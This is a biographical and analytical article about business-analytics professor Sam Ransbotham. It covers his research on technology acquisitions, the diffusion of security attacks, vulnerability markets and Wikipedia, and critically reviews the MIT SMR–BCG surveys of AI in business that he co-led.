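# Sam Ransbotham: Career, Research and Work on AI in Business

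## Education and career at Boston College

Sam Ransbotham is a professor of business analytics at Boston College's Carroll School of Management. In autumn 2026 he took the school's Peter F. Drucker Chair in Management Sciences, as Boston College announced in *New endowed chairholders* (2026). He also co-hosts *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast about AI in business, and was for years an academic editor at *MIT Sloan Management Review* (MIT SMR), a management magazine and research publisher at MIT.

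Ransbotham works mostly in the large overlap between two fields, information systems and business analytics. Information systems is the business-school discipline that studies how organisations and people use information technology. Its researchers focus less on building systems than on who adopts them, whether they pay and what goes wrong. One of Ransbotham's papers, for instance, examines whether electronic medical records change how long malpractice claims take to resolve. Business analytics is the use of data and statistical or machine-learning models to inform business decisions. His questions tend to come from information systems, and he answers them with large sets of records that people create as they use computers.

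### From chemical engineering to a doctorate

Ransbotham earned all three of his degrees at the Georgia Institute of Technology: a bachelor's in chemical engineering, an MBA and a PhD. He started a software company and ran it before he began the PhD. Boston College lists four United Nations bodies among the company's clients: the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, the Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome, the World Health Organization in Geneva and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which the university places in London. The WMO is based in Geneva, and the UN agency based in London is the International Maritime Organization, so the last entry may be a mistake.

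He finished the doctorate in March 2008. Sabyasachi Mitra, an associate professor in Georgia Tech's College of Management, chaired the dissertation committee and became a regular co-author. The dissertation, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, contains three essays on when a company should buy an emerging technology, how harmful innovations spread, and whether paying people to report software flaws slows that spread. Ransbotham introduced the two computer security essays as a sharp contrast to the one on buying companies, but all three are roughly about how a new technology gets from the people who have it first to everyone else, and what speeds or slows it.

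That question belongs to the diffusion of innovations, the theory of how, why and how fast new ideas and technologies spread through a population. Ransbotham gave an example in an interview with Hennessey (2014) for the university's *Chronicle*. When somebody finds a flaw in a piece of software, attackers do not all exploit it at once. They choose some flaws over others and learn to exploit some faster, much as customers do with new products. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard work on the subject, had complained that researchers nearly always assumed an innovation was good and ought to spread. Ransbotham took up that complaint in the dissertation and wrote about "negative innovations", those that society would like to stop.

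### When to buy a young technology company

The acquisition essay deals with innovations that companies do want. Large technology firms buy small ones to get new products faster than they could develop them themselves. A buyer can move early, when the price is low and nobody knows whether the technology will work, or wait until there is less doubt. Ransbotham found that the trade press recommended both approaches, but very little research had tested either.

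His case for moving early rests on real options, a way of valuing investments by analogy with financial options. The holder of an option pays a limited sum for the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. Greater uncertainty makes the option worth more because the holder can lose only that sum but could gain much more. Ransbotham treated a young company as mostly options because it has little existing business but many products it might yet make. A large firm can buy several such companies and drop the technologies that fail.

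A sensible seller will not accept less than the company could earn on its own, so the buyer gains only from what it can do with the technology that the seller could not. Young companies lack factories, distribution and capital, and the buyers in Ransbotham's data had plenty of all three (their assets averaged 117 times the price of the deal). An older company has already built more of this for itself, which leaves the buyer less to add. He expected exceptions for older companies with patents, which suggest ongoing research and unexplored products, and for private companies, which can use a rich buyer's help at any age because they cannot raise money on the stock market.

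To measure the value of each deal, Ransbotham used an event study, a method that estimates the worth of a piece of news from the movement of a share price. For each buyer he calculated the "abnormal return" on the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = return on the buyer's shares − return on the whole market

If the buyer's shares fell 3% on a day when the market fell 1%, the abnormal return was −2%. A more elaborate version first estimates how closely each share normally follows the market, using the 200 trading days that end ten days before the announcement. Ransbotham ran both versions and got similar results. He preferred the simple one because some firms bought companies so often that earlier deals fell inside the 200 days.

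He began with 361 announcements in the telecommunications industry between 1995 and 2001, and kept the 249 by equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Lucent. Telephone companies mostly bought customers and territory, which was not the point. Deals that fell through, missing share data and the plain difficulty of finding out when a small private company had started, or how many people it employed, cut the set to 141. The averages from Ransbotham look like this:

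| Company bought | Deals | Buyer's average abnormal return | t-statistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 141 | −1.01% | −3.06 |
| Younger half | 70 | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| Older half | 71 | −1.60% | −3.39 |
| Publicly traded | 47 | −2.68% | −4.95 |
| Private | 94 | −0.17% | −0.43 |

A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means chance alone would rarely produce the result. Buyers lost about 1% on the average deal, and purchases of older companies account for most of the loss.

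Older companies are also bigger and more often public, so averages like these cannot isolate the effect of age. Ransbotham therefore ran regressions that controlled for the target's number of employees, the buyer's size, debt and research spending, the price, the form of payment and the state of the stock market, among other things. When he added age by itself, the evidence for an effect was weak, with a t-statistic of −1.69, which meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for significance. The evidence was much stronger when he let the effect of age vary with whether the target had patents and whether it was private. His estimates imply that a doubling of the target's age lowered the buyer's return by about 2 percentage points if the target had no patents, and by about 3 points if it was publicly traded. Age had no measurable effect for targets with patents or for private targets.

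Ransbotham's strongest evidence is that investors marked down the shares of companies that bought old targets with no patents or old targets that were already publicly traded. He concluded that equity markets reward the purchase of younger companies, which slightly overstates his results. His fitted curve turns positive for very young targets, but buyers' returns for the younger half as a whole were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

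The size of the effect also calls for caution. The average buyer was worth $92 billion, and 2% of that is more than the average deal price of $1.25 billion. Either much of the result comes from smaller buyers, or investors were also reacting to what they learned about the buyer from the purchase. Ransbotham himself cautioned that share prices are an imperfect measure of true value, and that an early purchase that pleases investors may bring no lasting advantage. He also limited his claims to industries where both the technology and the market are very uncertain, as they were in telecommunications in those years.

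Ransbotham and Mitra (2006) presented an early version of the essay, *Target Age and the Valuation of Innovation Acquisitions in High Technology Industries*, at a conference two years before the dissertation. Ransbotham and Mitra (2010) published the final version, *Target Age and the Acquisition of Innovation in High-Technology Industries*, in the journal *Management Science*, adding a mathematical model and a second question about which companies get bought at all. They traced the gain from buying early to two sources. A young company's growth options are flexible, so they are more likely to fit the buyer's plans, and uncertainty about the company's value lowers its price. In this version, patents offered only partial protection against the effect of age, and only if they were recent. Companies that showed signs of quality were more likely to attract a buyer, and those with better access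 to capital were less likely to be bought.

### Posts, teaching and editorships

Ransbotham joined Boston College in 2008 as an assistant professor of information systems. He was an associate professor by March 2014 and is now a full professor in the Department of Business Analytics. He probably became a full professor after 2017, because that year he won an early-career prize that full professors cannot win, at least under its current rules.

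He teaches two courses, "Analytics in Practice" and "Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence". The Carroll School gave him its undergraduate teaching award in 2013. An older profile, Coursalytics' *Sam Ransbotham*, also lists him as an adviser to MBA students who specialised in marketing and information analytics, and as a member of the committee that set policy for the university's Linux computing cluster.

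He also edited for two of the main journals in his field. An associate editor typically picks the reviewers for a submitted paper and recommends what to do with it, and a senior editor has more say in the decision. Ransbotham became an associate editor at both *Information Systems Research* and *Management Science* in 2016, according to Boston College, and a senior editor at *Information Systems Research* in 2019. His biographies differ on whether he still holds these posts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Sam Ransbotham* lists them in the present tense, but the university's announcement of October 2026 puts them in the past, along with his editorship at the magazine. The announcement is the better guide because it is dated and very recent, so the editorships had ended by then.

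### Awards and the Drucker Chair

In 2014 the US National Science Foundation gave Ransbotham a CAREER award, which goes to junior faculty who do strong research, teach well and connect the two. The award provided $402,000 over five years for a project on negative innovations, as Hennessey reported. The project applied his dissertation's idea more broadly. Its summary, CPS-VO's *CAREER*, lists attacks on software flaws as one of many cases, along with biological weapons, doping in sport and intrusions on privacy. Ransbotham planned to model how such attacks spread among attackers, using theory that other scholars had developed for welcome inventions. The teaching part consisted of course material and workshops on security. The project ran from June 2014 to May 2020.

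The 2017 prize came from the Information Systems Society of INFORMS, the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences, which is the main international association for researchers in those fields. It honours people early in their careers who are on the way to making outstanding intellectual contributions to information systems. Under the 2026 rules in INFORMS's *ISS Sandra A. Slaughter Early Career Award*, candidates must have finished a doctorate or started a tenure-track job within the past 11 years, and the judges consider editorial appointments as well as publications. INFORMS's *ISS Award Winners* lists Ransbotham as one of four winners in 2017, with Gordon Burtch, Mingfeng Lin and Marius Florin Niculescu. Sandra Slaughter, the late Georgia Tech professor for whom the award is named, had sat on Ransbotham's dissertation committee.

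In 2010 INFORMS named Ransbotham runner-up for the best published paper in *Information Systems Research*, for an article that he and Mitra had developed from one of the security essays in his dissertation. Boston College made him its McKiernan Distinguished Fellow in 2017, an honour for professors who excel in research, teaching and their profession, and he later held the David J. Mastrocola Dean's Faculty Fellowship.

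The Drucker Chair is the most senior of these distinctions. John A. McNeice Jr., then a trustee of the university, endowed it in 1989 in honour of the management thinker Peter Drucker. Ransbotham is its third holder, after Frank Morris, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and the retirement researcher Alicia Munnell, who held it from 1997 to 2024. Ransbotham said the chair would support his work to "help beneficial ideas grow", nearly the opposite of the problem the National Science Foundation had funded him to study. He is also doing research with Paul Romer, a Carroll School colleague who won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on how new ideas drive growth.

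## Research on security, online communities and machine learning

### Two routes to a security breach

In *Choice and Chance*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2009) set out to explain why attackers target some organisations more than others. Theories from criminology fitted badly, because an attacker on the internet is anonymous, far away and hard to prosecute. They therefore took a grounded approach, gathering evidence first and building their categories from it. They interviewed 30 security staff at financial institutions, universities, non-governmental organisations and security companies, and watched operators at work in the data centre of a company that monitors other firms' networks. Because attackers are hard to reach, Ransbotham and Mitra read more than 150 postings in online discussion groups to learn what attackers want. They took their list of defences from government and industry guidelines.

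The resulting model has two routes to a breach. An attacker on the deliberate route ("choice") picks a victim and then looks for a way in, while an attacker on the opportunistic route ("chance") already has a way in and looks for anyone it works on.

In an attack by choice, the attacker might pick a well-known bank because it has money or because breaking into it would impress other attackers. The other motive in the postings was revenge. The attacker scans one of the bank's computers to see what services it runs, finds a database behind a web form, and types database commands into the form to create an account, a technique called SQL injection. If the bank's access controls do not stop the new account, the attacker gets in.

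A small manufacturer with little worth stealing can suffer a breach by chance. Someone may download a ready-made tool that signals one internet address after another until the manufacturer's computer answers. Worms can also spread without anyone searching for targets. The Blaster worm copied itself to any machine it could reach that had a particular vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. A firm's exposure to chance breaches depends mostly on how many addresses and open connections it has.

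An attacker can combine the two routes by scanning the internet for weak machines, then choosing the most valuable ones for individual attention. Ransbotham and Mitra expected defences to affect how far an attack gets rather than how many attacks begin, because trying takes almost no effort. Patching helps early, when the attacker is still looking for weaknesses. Filtering helps later, because a firm cannot block every suspicious signal without also blocking legitimate traffic.

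They tested part of this on 364 million alerts from 2006, drawn from the networks of 821 clients of SecureWorks, a security company in Atlanta. An alert records that traffic matched a "signature", a known pattern of attack or suspicious activity. SecureWorks's experts had already sorted common signatures by whether the activity was aimed at chosen victims. Each non-targeted signature produced about five times as many alerts as a targeted one, from about eight times as many source addresses.

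To compare how the two kinds of attack spread, Ransbotham and Mitra borrowed the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products:

share of unaffected firms newly affected each day = p + q × share of firms already affected

In the model, p is steady outside pressure and q is the effect of earlier cases, such as buyers copying one another. For non-targeted attacks, p was 0.005, which means the attacks reached about four of the 821 firms on the first day, and q was slightly negative, so the spread slowed over time. Targeted attacks started about 40% slower and then spread at an almost constant rate. Neither kind sped up as it spread, the way sales of a popular product do. The model explained only 1% of the variation, so individual attacks differed widely within each group.

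Ransbotham and Mitra found that a firm received more targeted probes on days when it also received more non-targeted scans, but this is thin evidence that scans lead to probes. Their coefficient of 0.056 relates the logarithms of the two counts, so a doubling of scans goes with roughly 4% more probes. They took it to mean that about 5% of scans turn into probes, which is a different and stronger claim. Both counts also come from the same day, so the regression cannot establish which came first.

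Probes had a stronger link with outright attacks, as doubling the number of probes was associated with about 25% more attacks. In his dissertation, Ransbotham also tracked individual source addresses to check whether the same attacker moved from one stage to the next. He found only weak evidence of progression from probing to attacking, although in the journal article he and Mitra described the check as giving similar results. Attackers change addresses often, so the weak result does not refute the model, but it leaves one of the model's central steps with little support.

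Ransbotham and Mitra had no measure of how attractive each firm was to attackers or how good its defences were, and none of their regressions has an actual breach as its outcome. Their most solid finding is that about 98% of the attacks were non-targeted, which means a firm cannot count on avoiding attack just because it is an unattractive target.

### Why paying for vulnerabilities might backfire

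Attackers on either route need vulnerabilities, so it matters who finds them first and whom the finder tells. Traditionally, well-meaning researchers reported them without pay to a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which contacted the software's vendor, waited for a patch and then warned the public. In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began buying these reports from researchers and passing them to vendors and to their own clients, a practice called market-based disclosure.

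Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, argued that a firm like this has a reason to leak what it buys. Their model has one intermediary, one well-meaning researcher, one hacker and a population of software users who would lose different amounts in an attack. The intermediary sets a reward for the researcher and a subscription fee for users, and everybody else reacts. A user subscribes if:

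loss from an attack × chance that the subscription prevents it > fee

Leaking raises that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher has a 50% chance of finding the vulnerability before the hacker does, and that in a fifth of those cases the hacker would later find it too. If the intermediary keeps the secret, a subscription removes a 10% risk, and a user with $10,000 at stake will pay up to $1,000 for it. If the intermediary leaks, non-subscribers are in danger every time the researcher finds the vulnerability first, so the same user will pay up to $5,000.

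Kannan and Telang concluded that an unregulated market almost always leaves society worse off than CERT's system, in which researchers are unpaid. The rewards themselves help in their model, because they make the researcher work harder, which discourages the hacker and makes the hacker less likely to find a vulnerability first. A market that could not leak vulnerability information would do better, but it would beat CERT only under certain conditions, because a monopolist still charges a fee that leaves some users unprotected. They preferred a publicly funded body that pays researchers, which always did better than the market in their model.

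### Two years of attacks

In the last essay of his dissertation, Ransbotham tested whether the fear of leaks was justified. He used more than 2.4 billion SecureWorks alerts from 2006 and 2007 and matched their signatures to the public National Vulnerability Database. The database gained 13,249 vulnerabilities in those two years, of which only 345 came first from iDefense or the Zero Day Initiative, the two firms then paying for reports. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 vulnerabilities for which Ransbotham had full data.

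He compared market-based disclosure with all other kinds, controlling for how hard each vulnerability was to exploit, what damage it could do, and whether a patch and a signature existed when it became public. The timing results below are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that, at any given moment, attackers were half as likely to start exploiting a vulnerability from the paid market as a comparable one from elsewhere. The p-values, calculated here from his standard errors, give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of disclosure had no effect.

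| Period after disclosure | Vulnerabilities exploited | Hazard ratio | Approximate p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole study | 153 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| First month | 74 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| First week | 39 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The estimated reduction in the first week is very large, and a week matters to people who have to install patches. But the estimate is based on 39 exploited vulnerabilities across all sources, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. There is stronger evidence that vulnerabilities from the paid market drew fewer alerts, about 28% fewer a day than others (p < 0.01).

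The odds of a vulnerability being exploited were about three times as high when a signature was already available at disclosure. Ransbotham took this as some evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how an attack works. Another possible explanation is that SecureWorks could not record an attack until it had a signature to match.

The paid market also handled a different mix of vulnerabilities. A larger share could expose confidential data or disable a system, and a smaller share came from poor checking of users' input. Ransbotham controlled for these differences, but not for others that could matter, such as how many people used the software.

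### How the result changed

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, a 2008 conference paper by Ransbotham, Mitra and Jon Ramsey, again found that exploitation came later and in smaller volume but was no less likely. Ramsey, SecureWorks's chief technology officer, had helped with the data. In 2012, the three published a version under the same title in *MIS Quarterly*, which also reported a lower risk of exploitation.

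Both versions use two years of alerts, so a longer record does not explain the change. The most likely explanation is that they define risk differently. The early version measured whether anyone had exploited a vulnerability by the end of the study. The journal version drew on the theory of how innovations spread, in which timing is central. If attackers take longer to exploit a vulnerability, the risk on most days is lower, even if they eventually exploit it.

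The early result was also not good evidence that there was no effect. The hazard ratio for the whole study was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.3, a range that includes both a large reduction and a modest increase. A change of method could easily make such an estimate statistically significant. The delay and the lower volume are safer conclusions because they appear in every version.

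The study compared different routes to disclosure, and every vulnerability in it became public. Later readers have sometimes stated the finding too broadly. Hui, Vance and Zhdanov (2016), for example, summarised it in *Securing Digital Assets*, a review of security research in *MIS Quarterly*, as a demonstration that disclosure reduces exploitation.

In the dissertation, Ransbotham suspected that the paid market worked more because it restricted who got the information than because it paid for it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) followed this up by comparing full and limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. This fits his suspicion but does not independently confirm it, because the data were again SecureWorks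 alerts from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University course summary.

The alerts are evidence against part of Kannan and Telang's objection. If iDefense or the Zero Day Initiative had leaked on a large scale, attackers should have exploited their vulnerabilities sooner and more heavily, but they exploited them later and less heavily. However, Kannan and Telang described a monopolist that nothing stopped from leaking, and in those years there were two firms, each with clients to lose. In their model, a market without leaks also does better than one with leaks, so Ransbotham's results are consistent with the model if the two firms did not leak. The alerts also count attempted attacks, not losses, and don't show how many users went unprotected because of the fee. Those unprotected users are why even a market without leaks can do worse than CERT in the model.

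### Bug bounties

Bug bounty programmes, a different kind of paid reporting, have since become common. In these, a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities in its own systems. The company has no subscribers, so it lacks the motive to leak that concerned Kannan and Telang, but it does have an incentive to keep the vulnerabilities secret.

Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, studied about 125,000 public reports that more than 14,000 researchers made to over 500 firms through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounty programmes. He argued that bounties had spread slowly because neither side could trust the other. A firm could refuse to pay by claiming that it already knew about a vulnerability, and researchers could not easily tell which firms did this. HackerOne discourages bad behaviour by publishing firms' response times and researchers' records. Wachs also found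 that researchers increasingly specialised in particular firms. In a 2019 HackerOne survey, which was not a representative sample, around 40% of researchers said they took part to learn and build a career, and 14% said they did so for the money.

Secrecy still causes conflict. Researchers want to publish their reports because a public record helps them find work, while firms worry about embarrassment. Only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities on HackerOne appear in its public listings, so Wachs's data cover the more open part of the market. He studied how the market works, whereas Ransbotham had tried to measure whether it reduces attacks.

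Bounties may also be most useful for less mature software. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a simulation of the vulnerability market, reached that conclusion and also found that paying for better tools to find vulnerabilities was a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stock of them. Because HackerOne makes its money from bounties, its finding in favour of tools is more credible than praise for bounties would be. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's bounty programme, went further in BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015), arguing that bounties are not an effective general approach beyond new releases. The article also raised the concern that large rewards could draw talented developers away from fixing bugs to hunting for them.

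Private trade in vulnerabilities continued alongside the bounties. NSS Labs' *The Known Unknowns* (2013) estimated that on any day between 2010 and 2012, privileged groups alone knew of at least 58 vulnerabilities in products from Microsoft and other makers. Half a dozen small companies could together supply more than 100 exploits, or working methods of attack, a year. Ransbotham's comparison starts when a vulnerability becomes public, so it misses most of the harm this private knowledge might cause.

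### Wikipedia and medical records

Ransbotham's work on online communities also relies on software records of what people do. In *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities*, Ransbotham and his Boston College colleague Gerald Kane (2011) examined what happens to Wikipedia articles as contributors come and go. They suspected that some turnover helps, even though retaining members seems the obvious goal for such a community. Newcomers would bring knowledge that the regulars lack, and the regulars would know how to turn it into a good article.

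They analysed the histories of 2,065 "featured" articles, a status that Wikipedia's volunteers give to the site's best work after a review. They measured success by promotion to this status and decline by its later loss. Articles did best with moderate turnover and worse with very little or a great deal. One strength of the study is that Wikipedia's own reviewers judged the quality, but every article in the sample had been featured at some point. The study is therefore better evidence about when good articles gain and lose that status than about why most articles never become good.

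*Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes* (2021), by Ransbotham, Eric Overby and Michael Jernigan, examines how electronic medical records affect malpractice claims. A detailed record of who did what, and when, might settle a dispute quickly, or it might give both sides too much data to sort through. The researchers found that claims were resolved about four months (12%) faster at hospitals with basic electronic records. A faster resolution is not necessarily fairer, and because hospitals choose when to adopt such systems, other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

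### An assistant that takes the user's side

In *Ubiquitous IT and Digital Vulnerabilities*, Ransbotham, Fichman and colleagues (2016) broadened "vulnerability" from software flaws to any susceptibility to harm that stems from digital technology, including harassment and loss of privacy. They argued that the features that make the technology useful also make it dangerous. For example, because digital content is easy to copy, harmful ideas spread as easily as good ones. They listed algorithmic ethics and bias among four topics that needed research, and warned that vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence might spread much faster than people could understand or counter them.

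In *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning* (2021), Kane, Amber Young, Ann Majchrzak and Ransbotham describe an imagined oppressive world, "Informania", in which machine-learning systems watch people everywhere and steer what they do. They trace the danger to how these systems take their behaviour from training data instead of following rules that somebody wrote, as a conventional program does.

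Their remedy is an "emancipatory assistant", another machine-learning system that works for one user. The idea draws on emancipatory pedagogy, a tradition in education that tries to help people recognise what limits their freedom and act on it. Suppose a video platform learns that a user watches longer when angry. An ordinary assistant might help the user find the next video, while an emancipatory one would explain the pattern, talk with the user about what they actually want, and work against the platform if necessary.

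Kane and colleagues give two sets of design principles, one for the near future and one for a more distant future. Their central principle is that designers should optimise the assistant for the user's emancipation, which should put it in conflict with an oppressive platform whenever their aims diverge. This is also the hardest principle to carry out, because somebody has to decide what counts as emancipation and how to measure it. An assistant that knows its user well enough to help would also give its maker much of the power that Kane and colleagues fear. They propose a design theory but did not build or test an assistant, so they have no evidence yet on whether one would make its users freer.

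## Editing MIT Sloan Management Review's studies of AI in companies

Alongside his academic research, Ransbotham spent about a decade helping MIT SMR study how companies use data and AI. The magazine runs research programmes called Big Ideas initiatives, each on one theme, and has recruited outside academics as guest editors for several of them. Ransbotham was one, and his colleague Gerald Kane was guest editor for digital business. Judging by his publications, Ransbotham's job was mostly research. He helped direct a yearly survey and was usually first author of the report on it, working with David Kiron, the MIT SMR editor who led the programme.

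Ransbotham became MIT Sloan Management Review's guest editor for data and analytics in 2014 or 2015. Boston College lists the role from 2014, but its short biography of him gives 2015, as does the magazine. He took on the artificial intelligence and business strategy initiative in 2017, when it published its first report, and also became a contributing academic editor in 2019. "AI editor" is a loose shorthand for the 2017 post, which he held as a professor leading one research programme, not as a staff journalist in charge of the magazine's AI coverage. He still held the post in November 2025 and had left it by October 2026.

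His best-known article from the data and analytics years is probably *Minding the Analytics Gap* (2015), written with Kiron and Pamela Prentice. According to a conference biography, *Sam Ransbotham, Ph.D*, it describes a growing gap between companies' capacity to produce analytical results and their ability to use them. He made much the same complaint about AI two years later.

### How the reports are made

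MIT SMR produces the AI reports with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. BCG sponsors the research, and its staff co-write the reports. The magazine discloses this on the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and Business Strategy* initiative.

The team surveys managers around the world in spring, interviews executives, and publishes a report in autumn. For the first, *Reshaping Business With Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues drew on survey responses from more than 3,000 people in 112 countries and interviews with more than 30 executives and technology experts. For the ninth, *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025), the team drew on 2,102 responses from 116 countries and 11 interviews, and also quoted a guest from Ransbotham's podcast.

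Each respondent answers for their organisation, so a "percentage of organisations" in these reports is a percentage of people who described their employer in a certain way. In 2017 the team found respondents through several channels, including MIT SMR's own readers and "other interested parties". People who read a management magazine and volunteer for a survey about AI are probably keener on AI than the average manager. The 2025 methods note states the number of respondents, industries and countries, but not how the team recruited people or whether it weighted their answers to match any wider population.

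Two points from Ransbotham's 2017 article on sampling bias, which appears in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies for AI and Cognitive Tools*, apply to his own surveys. He advised managers to ask what could have changed their data since its origin, and warned that a large sample can be internally consistent and still not reflect the population they care about. He described Boston College students who analysed reports of UFO sightings. The number of reports began to rise once people could use an online form instead of making a phone call, so the rise might not have reflected any change in what people saw.

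### Ambition, action and learning

The 2017 report was about a gap between what managers expected of AI and what their companies were doing with it. About 84% of respondents thought AI would give their organisation a competitive advantage, but only 23% said it had built AI into any of its products or processes, and 5% had done so extensively. Another 23% had pilot projects, and the rest had neither. Fewer than 39% of companies had a strategy for AI.

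Ransbotham and colleagues blamed management more than technology for holding back AI in companies. Respondents ranked competing priorities and unclear business cases above weak technical capabilities as barriers. Many companies also misunderstood what machine learning required at the time. A Microsoft data scientist described clients who wanted a system to predict when machines would break down but had hardly any recorded breakdowns for it to learn from. Airbus had years of production records. Its system matched new problems on the A350 assembly line with similar past ones and recommended what had worked, which cut the time lost to disruptions by more than a third.

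The team sorted organisations into four groups by how well they understood AI and how far they had adopted it. In the most advanced group, the "Pioneers" (19%), 85% of respondents said their organisation understood how to train an algorithm, compared with 7% among the "Passives" (36%). Part of this gap results from the sorting itself, because the team used answers about understanding to form the groups.

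Managers were also too optimistic about timing. In 2017, 63% expected AI to have a large effect on their organisation's products and services within five years. In 2022, only 52% of respondents worked at organisations that were even piloting or deploying AI.

By 2020 the main question had become why so few companies that adopted AI benefited from it. That year's survey found that only 11% of companies were succeeding with AI, according to Boston College's *Information Systems professor hosts new podcast on AI and business*. The 2020 report, *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning*, offered organisational learning as an explanation, meaning an organisation's ability to change what it knows through experience, for example by running experiments and reviewing failures. Companies that were better at it were more likely to get significant financial benefits from AI.

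The 2022 report turned to individual workers. Organisations whose employees got value from AI were 5.9 times as likely to see significant financial benefits as those whose employees did not, according to BCG (2022). Such ratios are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, though the reports encourage readers to treat them as advice. A profitable company can afford better tools and more training, so the financial benefits may come before employees get value from AI. A respondent who is enthusiastic about AI may also report both happy employees and good returns, regardless of what the company's accounts show.

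### What counts as adoption

The longest-running figure in the series is AI adoption, the share of respondents whose organisation is piloting or deploying AI:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 46% | 44% | 53% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 50% | 70% | 72% |

Half of the 46% in 2017 were companies running pilots. In the original report, the team called only the other half adopters, so the later label makes AI adoption in 2017 look further along than it did then.

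The fall from 57% to 50% between 2020 and 2023 is odd, since companies were probably not giving up on AI. In the 2024 report *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues attribute it to two opposing trends. More companies were using AI, but people's idea of what counts as AI kept changing as systems that had once seemed magical became routine. A manager who called a product-recommendation system AI in 2018 might have thought of it as ordinary software by 2023. If this is right, the series measures what managers call AI as well as what their companies do. The 2017 methods note included a warning that the definition of AI was changing rapidly.

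The team said generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, caused the jump to 70% in 2024. More than 54% of organisations were piloting or deploying generative AI at the time. A year later the team relabelled the whole series "traditional AI" and gave generative AI a separate figure of 70%. This contradicts the earlier explanation, because the series cannot be about traditional AI alone if generative AI caused the jump.

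Other answers also changed sharply in 2024. The share of respondents who called AI core to their business strategy fell from 61% to 38% in one year, while adoption rose by 20 points. The share with a strategy for AI was 39%, down from 59% in 2020 and back to its 2017 level. Ransbotham and colleagues suggested that generative AI had forced executives to rethink existing plans. That is plausible, but a change in who answered the survey could produce the same pattern, and the 2024 methods note does not explain recruitment either. The results are credible for the general direction since 2017, but not for the size of any one-year change.

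### Learning to manage uncertainty

In the rest of the 2024 report, the team proposed that AI also helps organisations learn, and that this learning prepares them for surprises. Estée Lauder, for instance, uses AI to spot a sudden fashion for a colour, find existing products that match it among hundreds of shades, and repackage them for the trend.

To test the idea, the team asked 3,467 respondents whether they agreed with nine statements. Five were about learning in general ("My organization tolerates failures in experiments") and four were about learning with AI. The team called organisations that scored high on both (15% of the sample) "Augmented Learners" and those that scored low on both (59%) "Limited Learners".

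| Share of respondents | Limited Learners | Augmented Learners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prepared for the loss of knowledge when staff leave | 39% | 83% |
| Prepared for disruption from new technology | 49% | 86% |
| Prepared for regulatory disruption | 48% | 79% |
| Some revenue benefit from AI | 71% | 99% |

These gaps in confidence are large, but the survey did not follow companies through an actual disruption to see which coped. The test is also somewhat circular, because people who agree that their organisation learns from AI are likely to agree with other favourable statements about it, including that it is well prepared. Company records or a later follow-up would have been much better evidence.

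One of the report's recommendations also relies on an error. The report says that 29% of organisations have good general learning, and that only 15% "of those" use AI to improve it. But the 15% is a share of all organisations, so about half of those with good general learning were already learning with AI. The missed opportunity is therefore much smaller than the recommendation implies.

### The Emerging Agentic Enterprise

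The 2025 report is about agentic AI, systems that can plan and carry out multistep tasks with limited human direction. Ransbotham and colleagues argued that these systems do not fit the way companies manage either machines or workers. Companies expect a machine to behave predictably and write down its value over time, while they supervise workers and expect them to improve. An AI agent is property like a machine, but its output is unpredictable enough to need supervision, and it can improve with use.

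The most quoted finding is that 76% of respondents see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Only 35% said their organisation had adopted it, so more than half of those who gave the coworker answer must have worked somewhere that had not. In a separate question about the roles AI plays now, 26% said it acted as an assistant and 11% as a colleague. The 76% is better read as an opinion about what the technology resembles than as a description of working life. The opinion may not be new. In the 2022 survey, before agents were common, 60% of employees saw AI as a coworker, but the alternative then was "job threat", so the two figures do not form a trend.

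Ransbotham and colleagues also did not specify whether the 35% includes pilots. BCG's press release described these companies both as having begun to use agentic AI and as "already exploring" it, while MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* describes them as "already deploying" it. Another 44% planned to adopt it soon.

The report's claim that agentic AI has spread faster than generative AI conflicts with figures in the previous year's report. Agentic AI reached 35% in two years. Generative AI had reached 54% by spring 2024, and the team said many of the tools had been in their infancy less than two years earlier.

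### Four tensions

Most of the report is about four tensions that arise because an AI agent is part tool and part coworker. The first is between scalability and adaptability. Goodwill, a charity that resells donated goods, is piloting AI to sort clothing. A rigid process would let it handle huge volumes cheaply, but the donations vary so much that the system also has to learn distinctions such as cashmere from a wool blend. Too much standardisation would remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

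The tension between experience and expediency is about money. A company that invests early builds skill but may be left with obsolete technology, and one that waits may fall behind. Agents lose value as their training data becomes outdated and gain value as their owners refine them, so the usual depreciation schedules don't fit them well. Capital One chose to build one large platform that supports dozens of uses. Smaller separate tools have more predictable costs, but a company can end up with dozens that don't work together.

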